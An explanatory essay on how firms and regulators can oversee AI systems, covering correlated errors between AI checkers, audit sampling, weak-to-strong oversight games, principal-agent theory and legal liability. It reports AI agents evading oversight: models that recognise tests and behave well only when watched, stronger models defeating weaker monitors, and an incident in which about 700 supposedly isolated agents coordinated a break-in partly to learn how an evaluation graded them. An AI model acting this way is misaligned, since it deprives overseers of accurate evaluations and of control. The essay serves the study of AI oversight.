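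Liability rules can change the firm's choice by making the firm pay for more of the harm. In Catalini and colleagues' model, this raises the checking budget. If the budget in the earlier example rose from £10 to £100, the firm would check its choice of supplier as well as its invoices. If checking were still too expensive, a firm facing the full cost of failure might leave the task to people. Catalini and colleagues expect expert checkers to concentrate in fields such as health care and finance, where failure is costly for the firm, while firms in other fields release more work unchecked.

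But the law can only make a firm pay for harm that someone can trace to it. A customer who loses money on a wrong payment can complain the same day, while a job applicant rejected by a faulty program may never learn of the error. A small company may also cause more harm than it can pay for.

Even a firm that bears the whole loss may not check. Knight Capital had its own money at stake and every financial reason to prevent a failure, yet nobody there checked the installation of its new trading software. A higher penalty might have made little difference. Liability works better when managers know where the danger is, which is one reason to combine it with required checks.

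Catalini and colleagues expect some AI companies to sell insured results, promising to pay if the software fails. To make money, such a company would need to know how often its software goes wrong, and it could charge less for work that is easier to check. But insurance can weaken the incentive to check. If the accounts office pays the same premium however careful it is, it saves £20,000 by skipping the checks and leaves the insurer with the losses. The insurer would have to inspect the office's checking or make the office pay part of each claim.

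Shared software makes these risks harder to insure. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about £10 million a year, and claims will exceed £20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms use the same AI model and fail together, the average is still £10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion in one year out of 100. If the insurer doesn't have £1 billion, some of the harm will fall on the people it was supposed to protect.

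## Can software check software?

Optimists expect software to do most of the checking. If it can, people need to check only the checking software, and that job needn't grow with output. Suppose a software agent processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets 200 wrong. A second program checks them all and flags 180 of those 200, along with 490 correct invoices. At five minutes each, a clerk needs about 56 hours to check the 670 flagged invoices and another 25 to check a random 300 of the rest. Checking all 10,000 would take about 833 hours.

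If output rises tenfold, she can still audit 300 invoices, but she now has 6,700 flagged ones to go through, and most are false alarms. The optimists therefore need checkers that catch most errors and raise few false alarms. They also need the second program to catch the first one's errors, which is less likely if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a second check adds little

Researchers call such mistakes correlated errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1% (10% of 10%). In general,

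share that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share each one misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same errors. At 0.5, they miss 5.5% together. Of 200 wrong invoices, 11 would get past both checkers instead of 2.

The formula also applies when one program checks another's work. Suppose each program alone would get 10% of invoices wrong, and that when both get the same invoice wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The checker objects whenever the two answers differ.

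| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| Checker objects | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong, so the error passes | 1% | 5.5% |
| Error rate of approved invoices | 1.2% | 6.0% |

An invoice approved by the correlated checker is five times as likely to be wrong. The checker also objects half as often, so a manager who only counts objections might think the work had improved. It would judge 90% of all invoices correctly but catch only 45% of the errors.

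Catalini and colleagues call this problem false confidence. In their model, a firm uses whichever check is cheaper, a person's or a machine's, and machine checks get cheaper as computing does. More tasks then count as checked, even if the checker shares the first system's blind spots. The model shows what would follow if errors were strongly correlated, but it doesn't measure how correlated they are. In the example, even the correlated checker cuts the error rate from 10% to 6%, which could be well worth the cost. The danger is that the firm stops using human checkers because the two programs agree so often.

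### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would both be marked wrong for choosing the right answer.

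Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the Qwen model 41%.

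A firm might hope to solve the problem with a panel of models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. At that level, two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss about 4.5%. For a panel of *k* models,

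number of independent votes it is worth = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*].

Nine models were therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models like them could never raise that figure above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models that anyone can download, which were worth 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random training seed did not remove the shared errors.

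In Kohli's study, people's errors were less alike, and a human panel was worth 5.8 votes by the same measure. That comparison probably favours people, because a majority of other people decided the right answers. Many of the statements were also ambiguous, and each model disagreed with the majority on about a third of them. Models might make fewer shared errors when comparing an invoice with an order, where the right answer is clearer.

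### AI reviewers at work

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers catch errors that ordinary tests miss. Three Claude models reviewed 90 changes that software agents had written for Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong after stricter tests and a recheck. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort. The most capable model accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no other combination of model and effort level accepted fewer. Its reviews cost about nine cents each.

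The sample was deliberately hard because it left out every error that ordinary tests had caught. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Without those 32 changes, the evidence that more effort helps no longer held up. The study had no human reviewers for comparison. Two of its three authors work for a company that makes a tool with this kind of reviewer.

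Even a reviewer this weak could help people decide where to look. Across all models and effort levels, the reviewers wrongly rejected about 9% of the correct changes. Suppose 600 changes arrive and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer that catches 55% of the wrong ones and rejects 9% of the correct ones flags 100 changes, 55 of which are wrong. A person who reads only those finds an error in more than half of them instead of one in six. She may also miss fewer of the errors in the changes she reads, because people search better when errors are common. But the 500 changes she doesn't read contain 45 errors.

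*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a similar division of labour, in which AI reviews every change and a person decides which ones also need human review. This works only if the AI reviewer gives that person some sign of where its reviews may be unreliable.

Software reviewers are likely to miss problems that they can't recognize from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments, each using five functions with one planted bug in each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. When the bugs depended on outside knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the bug. These samples are far too small to estimate a general rate, but the same problem would arise in an accounts office, where no program can apply a discount that a buyer agreed by phone and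 never wrote down.

Evidence comparing AI reviewers directly with people is better in science than in programming. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The best model scored 60% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

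The AI models also repeated each other more than people did. Criticisms from two different models matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel may therefore bring in more new points than adding a third AI reviewer to two others. The quality scores are hard to compare because the researchers limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while people averaged about nine. A person who lists every small concern will score worse than a model that keeps only its best points. The study also rated only the criticisms reviewers made, so it can't show what all of them missed.

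According to Trębacz's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), OpenAI uses AI to review every proposed change to its internal code, and more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The same model writes and reviews code, which is the arrangement most likely to produce correlated errors. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) adds that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and that OpenAI chose to reduce false alarms even though this meant missing more errors.

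These figures suggest that developers find the comments useful, but they don't show how many errors the reviewer missed. A reviewer that comments only when it is fairly sure will often fail to flag code that is wrong. Trębacz names over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

AI reviewers can also create work for people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 57% of the review conversations AI started on public projects contained a suggested code change, compared with 21% of those people started. Someone has to decide whether to accept each suggestion. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* cites earlier studies in which AI review reduced manual effort but produced more comments and didn't make reviews faster.

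### Can a weaker system supervise a stronger one?

A firm may have to use a checker less capable than the system it checks, because its best model is doing the work or because people have more reason to trust an older one. Early results were encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant or the people alone. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse than their AI would have done alone, so combining a person with a machine doesn't guarantee an improvement.

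Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight between AI models changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D* ÷ 400)),

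where *D* is how many points the opponent is ahead. In a game that favours neither side, an overseer 400 points behind wins about one time in eleven. Real oversight may favour one side, so the researchers also estimated how much general ability helps each side in each game. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
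|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly the enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program on purpose | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The debate result looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

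The estimates already allow for the most promising strategy, a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 66% of the time, because the losses compound as they do in Williamson's hierarchy.

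The figures are a poor guide to ordinary mistakes because the researchers told the stronger models to defeat the weaker ones, whereas a program that misreads an invoice doesn't usually hide the error. The games were also much simpler than real work, and the percentages come from trend lines fitted to the results. The differences between the games are more useful. In Debate, extra ability helped the judge but not the debater, while in Backdoor Code it helped the attacker more than the overseer. A weaker checker therefore has a better chance if its task makes faults easier to find than to hide.

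A record of how the stronger system reached its answer could also help. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

### Auditing the checker

People can measure how well a checker works by examining a random sample of what it approved. If a share *p* of approved items is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives

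(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

An auditor who makes *n* random checks and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the error rate, *p*, is below about 3/*n*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

The clerk's 300 checks could expose a bad checking program. If the second program catches 180 of the 200 wrong invoices, 20 remain among the 9,330 it approves, and she will find no errors about half the time. If it catches only 90, like the correlated checker, 110 remain among 9,420, and she will find no errors only about 3% of the time. This is probably the optimists' best reply to the warning about false confidence, because her audit doesn't depend on how often the two programs agree. Catalini and colleagues also think sampling is inevitable, since people can't check everything.

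Confirming a very low error rate takes many checks. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approved invoices are wrong takes about 30,000 checks with no errors found, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each. A firm with 10 million invoices a month could check 0.3% of them, but the clerk's office would have to check every invoice its software approved for more than three months. If one error turns up in *n* checks, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the same conclusion takes about 47,000 checks.

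The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she catches only a share *c* of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*cn*). People missed 30% of the rare tools in the search experiment described earlier. An auditor who missed the same share of errors would need about 43,000 clean checks instead of 30,000. Her employer could estimate *c* by planting known errors in the sample.

Sampling works best for errors that are fairly frequent and independent of each other, such as misread digits. But if one payment in a million is a ruinous fraud, 30,000 random checks have only about a 3% chance of including one.

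Linked errors make a sample less informative than it looks. Suppose a faulty update disables the checker on one day in fifty, and an auditor checks 1,000 invoices a day for 30 days. Her 30,000 checks cover only 30 days, and more than half the time none of those days will be a bad one. She can conclude from 30 good days only that fewer than about one day in ten is bad. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that when one checker judged a group of answers in AI training, its mistakes tended to occur together within the group, although differences in difficulty may explain some of the pattern. Adding more checkers to a vote doesn't weaken the link between one checker's mistakes within a group.

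Deliberate errors are even harder to guard against. A system that could recognise an audit might behave well only during audits, like the employees in Calvo and Wellisz's model who work only when watched. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the sample after the work is finished. But a system could still save its misconduct for one very large payment, and a second system could collude by approving it. Limiting the size of payments would help more than enlarging the sample.

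## How do software agents differ from employees and firms?

Much of the research on oversight is about employees and firms, and software agents differ from both in ways that could change the results. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, for example, employees work more when they are more likely to be caught shirking because they would lose pay, but a software agent has no pay to lose.

| | Employees | Firms | Software agents | Oversight of software agents |
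|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and dismissal | Work for pay and can lose the job | Owners gain or lose money | Earn nothing, but people can switch them off | Easier to stop, harder to motivate |
| Copying | Impossible | Must hire to expand | Takes minutes | Easier to correct, harder to keep track of |
| Speed | Human | Mostly human | Many actions a minute | Harder while work is under way |
| Records | Partial | Accounts and documents | Can cover every action | Easier, if someone can read them |
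| Shared faults | Some | Some | Nearly all, among copies | Harder |
| Assets to seize | Wages and savings | Company property | None of their own | Harder |
| Legal personality | Yes | Yes | No | Harder when several companies are involved |
| People inside who can refuse or report | The employee | The staff | None | Harder |

### What takes the place of pay

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest, when you can't fully see what they do or know, the principal-agent problem. The principal is whoever delegates the work, and a common remedy is to pay for results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. Hard work raises his chance of finding $2,000 of gold from one in three to two in three, and otherwise he finds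 $500 worth. Without a bonus he has no reason to make the effort, so the employer can expect $1,000. A bonus of $100 for the larger find is enough to make him work hard, and then

expected profit = 2/3 × ($2,000 − $100) + 1/3 × $500 ≈ $1,433.

A $100 bonus means nothing to a program that processes invoices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that incentive pay doesn't work on software agents, which leaves human review and built-in limits. It adapts a way of adding up the costs of delegation that the economists Jensen and Meckling proposed in 1976:

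cost of delegating = monitoring + built-in limits + losses that still occur.

Suppose an accounts office uses software to make payments and has a clerk review every payment above £1,000. The reviews cost £3,000 a month, and bad payments cost another £500. If she reviews only payments above £10,000, the reviews cost £500 and bad payments cost £2,000. The monthly total falls from £3,500 to £2,500, so the office saves money by letting the software make more payments without review, even though it loses four times as much to bad payments.

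Letting a software agent keep its position, memory and reputation might replace pay as an incentive. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes contracts that set how long a personal software agent keeps each of these while working for the same user over many weeks. According to the paper, such a contract works only if the software's behaviour responds to it. Researchers could test this by giving the same software the same tasks with and without the promise that it will keep its memory. If its work doesn't change, the promise can't replace a bonus as an incentive.

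Training is the closest thing to pay that software agents have today, since developers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. Developers set those rewards, often months before an accounts office installs the software. The office can change an employee's bonus next week, but it usually can't retrain the model.

When an office dismisses an employee, it also gets rid of that employee's faults. But if it replaces a software agent with another copy of the same model, the new copy will probably make the same mistakes.

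### Copies, speed and records

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how large a group of software agents can be. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the break-in and reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's software agents, supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

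If each of the 1,200 software agents had an independent 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. The fact that 700 did suggests that the agents shared an inclination, influenced each other, or both. An overseer who had tested one agent alone and found that it seldom misbehaved would have badly underestimated what the group might do.

The number of messages also matters, because a person reading 70,000 of them at ten seconds each would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual ways of controlling a delegate (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on software that acts at superhuman speed and scale.

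The overseer's main advantage over an ordinary manager is having records of what software agents did, since a manager can't replay an employee's day. Economic theory suggests how valuable these records could be. Mookherjee explains that standard models don't easily account for why firms have managers at all. If communication took no time or effort, an owner could do at least as well by collecting everyone's information and giving every instruction herself. Software agents make information much easier to collect, but the owner still has to find time to understand it. The theory also requires rules that give everyone a reason to report honestly.

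A log of actions may also leave out why the software acted. Rauba and colleagues list three reasons why a supervising program can't see all the information its subordinates have. Each subordinate works from its own limited store of recent text, which the supervisor doesn't share. The numbers inside the model determine its behaviour but are hard to interpret. And when the software explains a decision, the explanation may be a plausible story produced afterwards rather than a record of how it decided. All three reasons also apply to a human overseer, so a complete record of payments is better evidence of what happened than of what the software will do next.

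### Can software agents tell when someone is watching?

Calvo and Wellisz's firm can keep growing only if its workers can't tell when their supervisors are watching. Software agents meet a similar condition if they can't tell tests from real work. Suppose a software agent misbehaves in a share *m* of the jobs it takes to be real and never misbehaves in a job it takes to be a test. If it recognises a share *q* of tests, and mistakes a share *f* of real jobs for tests, then

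misconduct in tests = *m*(1 − *q*)

misconduct in real work = *m*(1 − *f*).

Suppose software misbehaves in 2% of the jobs it classifies as real (*m*) and in none that it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 90% of tests (*q*) and mistakes 10% of real jobs for tests (*f*), the developer sees misconduct in 0.2% of tests, but it occurs in 1.8% of real jobs, nine times as often. If the software instead mistakes 90% of real jobs for tests, both figures are 0.2%. Software that classified every job as a test would behave well in all of them, and the test results would be accurate. Tests understate misconduct when the software can distinguish them from real jobs.

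In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that an AI model's awareness of being evaluated rose during an experimental training run. This weakens the comparison with employees, because the workers in Calvo and Wellisz's model don't get better at spotting a supervisor. Training may teach software to behave well, to recognise tests, or both, and the test results won't show which.

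However, a rise in awareness during tests shows only that *q* has increased. To measure how misleading test results are, researchers would also need to know how often the same model mistakes real work for a test.

An auditor can choose her sample after the work is finished, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't, because the model hasn't done any work for customers yet. The developer could build tests from records of real jobs that earlier models did, which should make the tests harder for the new model to distinguish from real work.

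Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

### Does principal-agent theory apply to AI?

Economists have studied delegation for decades, so their work might show how much people stand to lose by delegating to AI. The economist Robin Hanson raised this idea in 2019 in response to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described two ways people could gradually lose control. In one, AI gets very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, and society drifts away from what people actually want. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and eventually stop cooperating.

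Hanson's reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Someone who works for you can earn extra because you can't see everything they know and do. Economists call this extra an agency rent.
2. It is plausible that rents and other losses from delegation grow in line with the amount of work delegated. Twice as much activity brings about twice the benefit and twice the loss.
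3. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, unclear results, and delegates who can easily coordinate with each other. Greater intelligence isn't one of them. Most models already assume that delegates reason perfectly, and they typically find modest losses.
4. Anyone who thinks that smarter AI will leave people much worse off should therefore explain what makes AI different.

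Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers. He doubts that the king would do worse, on average, with cleverer ones.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, answered Hanson with examples of real kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Edward V of England, a child, lost his throne and probably his life to his protector, who became Richard III. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study delegation where courts and other institutions punish serious betrayal. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions that could also restrain powerful AI. The examples are weaker evidence about the effect of intelligence, since adult rulers lost their thrones to advisers too. One reader pointed out that the useful comparison is how often this happened to child rulers and how often to adults.

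In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large agency rents. He said it didn't, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents, save them, and end up with more influence than people. If people's wealth rose from 100 to 150 while the wealth controlled by AI systems rose from 0 to 300, people would be 50% richer, but their share of the total would fall from 100% to a third. Christiano thinks people would be worse off in absolute terms only if the two sides then came into conflict. Models of delegation predict the size of a rent, but not how the recipient will use it.

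Carlier and Davidson found more basic problems with applying the models. They searched widely and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the delegate reasons better than the principal (the person delegating). Results also depend heavily on each model's assumptions. Above all, most models assume that the principal knows every action the delegate could take. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it uses a chemical reaction that nobody had thought to forbid, which consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the air. An economist can model this by assuming that nobody foresaw the reaction, but the disaster then follows directly from that assumption, so the model can't show how likely such an oversight is.

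In the comments on the review, Hanson objected that he had claimed only that the other side bore the burden of argument. He also said that simple models can be useful even when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions, as with supply and demand. Carlier and Davidson agreed that new models might help, especially for estimating the size of AI's agency rents. More complex tasks should raise those rents, while competition should lower them, since people can easily copy AI and have the copies compete for the work. But copies that share the same aims may not compete, so ten of them bidding for a job could behave like one bidder.

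Some of the difficulties on Hanson's own list are reasons to worry about software agents. Their actions can be hard to follow, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that they can coordinate easily, even when developers mean to keep them apart. But Hanson also lists the difficulty of delegating to someone who is hard to replace, and a software agent is usually easy to replace. The dispute is therefore partly about which of these differences matters most, and economic theory can't settle that without measurements.

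Later researchers mostly apply the theory instead of asking whether it fits software agents. Rauba and colleagues argue that it fits whenever the agents have information their supervisor lacks and goals that conflict with the supervisor's. Economists distinguish hidden actions, such as working less hard than agreed, from hidden information, such as abilities the agent conceals. Rauba and colleagues suggest addressing hidden actions with closer monitoring or feedback based on results, and hidden information with tests that distinguish software with the right aims from software that only appears to have them. Such tests are hard to apply if the software recognises that it is being tested.

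The theory can be useful even if the software isn't greedy. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) compares employees, who may hold back effort because someone else gets the reward, with AI, which may pursue the wrong goal because people described it badly or because training gave it contradictory goals. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers shopping assistants that recommend more expensive products to users they infer are rich, even when a user has asked them not to. The user loses money in the same way as a client with a dishonest broker, but the paper makes no assumption about whether the assistant has intentions.

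Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already drawn on another part of economics, the study of incomplete contracts, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Contracts between people seldom cover every situation, and neither do instructions to software. An accounts office can partly deal with this by listing what the software may do, such as paying suppliers already on its books, instead of trying to list everything it mustn't do. Economists have studied how best to restrict a delegate's choices, but Carlier and Davidson point out that these economists assume the restrictions hold. Restrictions on software can fail, as they did for OpenAI's 1,200 software agents, which were supposed to be isolated.

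### When more software agents help

Experiments on groups of software agents give more direct evidence than analogies with firms. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single software agent with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The single agent and the teams had similar computing budgets, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more work. The table shows average success rates on four of the sets.

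| Task | One software agent | Team with a central coordinator | Team whose members talk to each other | Team whose members work separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

Teams did much better at financial analysis because parts of the work can be done at the same time. One member can look into regulation while others examine other parts of the question, whereas a lone software agent has to work through them one at a time and may not look widely enough.

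Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked what materials were available, and a third made the wall. Only the third job was worth giving to a separate agent, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

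The economics of coordination would predict this pattern. Kim and colleagues also found that adding software agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. One kind of team still did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, so the 45% threshold isn't strict.

The figures most relevant to oversight concern errors. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in the separate arrangement, where a program joined the members' results without comparing them, and 4.4-fold in the central arrangement, where a coordinator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. These numbers estimate how much extra work the members' coordination failures caused, and don't mean that the team gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a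 single software agent.

A central coordinator is therefore better at containing errors, though it requires nearly five times as much coordination overhead as separate work. It may also give a human overseer one place to inspect the results. But if the coordinator misinterprets the overseer's instructions, it may pass the mistake on to every agent it coordinates.

The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Two further sets of tasks, one in programming and one in using a command line, had only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so one more success raised a score by five percentage points. Teams did slightly worse than one software agent on the programming tasks, and the central arrangement did 19% worse on the command-line tasks. Better models may coordinate better, but they will also succeed more often alone, so a team will have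 less to add.

Kim and colleagues compared ways of organising a team, while *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the size of teams that built applications. The paper's title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Each software agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and in larger teams the overhead of coordination dominated.

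That doesn't make eight the ideal number, because the team's total token use kept rising. If one software agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight use 60,000 each, each member uses 40% fewer tokens but the team uses nearly five times as many. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests learning from how firms grow, and comparing designs that differ by one agent. A ninth member is worth adding if it improves the result by more than it costs, including the cost of checking its work.

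### Who answers for what software agents do?

Legal oversight of firms depends partly on people inside and around them. Auditors examine the accounts, directors have to keep themselves informed, and a company usually has to pay for harm its staff cause at work. Many of these rules already apply to software, because a person or company is using it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2024. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An American court let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as the employer's agent in the legal sense. So a firm can't escape responsibility just by blaming its software, and the supplier may be responsible too.

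Software agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken actions that nobody could undo. A director who knows this, or ought to, would also have trouble claiming that the next such failure was unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts generally ask whether a kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen.

A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 is testing what developers owe the public. The suit cites the Hugging Face incident, among others. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

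Laws written for ordinary software may fit software agents badly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. A software agent, however, may take on new tasks and tools as it works. Most of the Act's duties, including the human oversight required by Article 14, apply only to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that software agents don't necessarily count as high-risk. A program that pays invoices, for example, probably wouldn't be classified that way.

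When several parties contribute to what a software agent does, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake, which is called the "many-hands problem". Suppose one company makes the model, a second builds an invoice program around it, and a clerk in an accounts office decides which accounts the program can use. If the program makes a wrong payment, each of them may know only part of what happened. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews a proposal to identify the responsible party by how closely it was involved, its power to supervise, and its ability to control the software directly. These three tests point to different parties here, because the clerk was most closely involved, her employer had the power to supervise, and the two software companies could change how the program behaved.

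Speed is also a problem for regulators. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that authorities that check in only occasionally lack the tools to oversee software agents and intervene when necessary. A company's annual audit can work because payments usually leave records and the company will still exist next year. A software agent may finish thousands of actions and disappear before anyone asks about it.

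In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt proposes, among other measures, making software agents more visible to outsiders and clarifying who is liable for them. Blycha and colleagues go further and propose a public register that ties each agent to an identified person or company. A program would check each action against the relevant contracts and laws before the agent took it, and someone could withdraw the agent's authority. This scheme could make it easier to find who is responsible, but it wouldn't help with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues list testing in practice among the work still to do.

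Under strict liability, whoever uses a software agent would pay for the harm it causes, even if they had been careful. This would avoid long arguments about what a clerk should have noticed, but Blycha and colleagues warn that firms might stop using software agents if they had no practical way to limit or insure the risk.

### Is a group of software agents a firm without staff?

Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office in 2025. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked persuasively. By the end of the month the shop had lost money. Anthropic later tried again with better models and tools and a second software agent as chief executive, and the shop did much better. But when the same system ran a vending machine at The Wall Street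 Journal, it gave away a PlayStation, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

Software agents can therefore divide a small firm's work among themselves, including the manager's job. The experiment doesn't show how much the software chief executive helped, because Anthropic changed several things at once. A manager built from similar software may also fall for the same tricks as the agents it manages.

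Unlike a firm, a group of software agents can't legally own property or be sued in its own name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think this will become a serious gap, and in *How to Count AIs* they illustrate it with a story set in 2030. A man lets a software assistant speed up his home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself and consults programs from several other companies. Months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the contractor's network or how many programs there were.

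Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie every action by AI to a responsible person. They also want it to be able to punish the AI itself when no person could have prevented the harm, which requires knowing which AI to punish. Their solution is an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI runs. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and it could act only by using a secure digital certificate. They expect such companies to become coherent and law-abiding:

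1. AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would own these.
2. The AI that manages an A-corp could lose them by giving control to AI with different goals, so it would choose and check its subordinates carefully.
3. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money.
4. The survivors would have consistent goals, and would avoid breaking the law because damages would leave them with less to spend on those goals.

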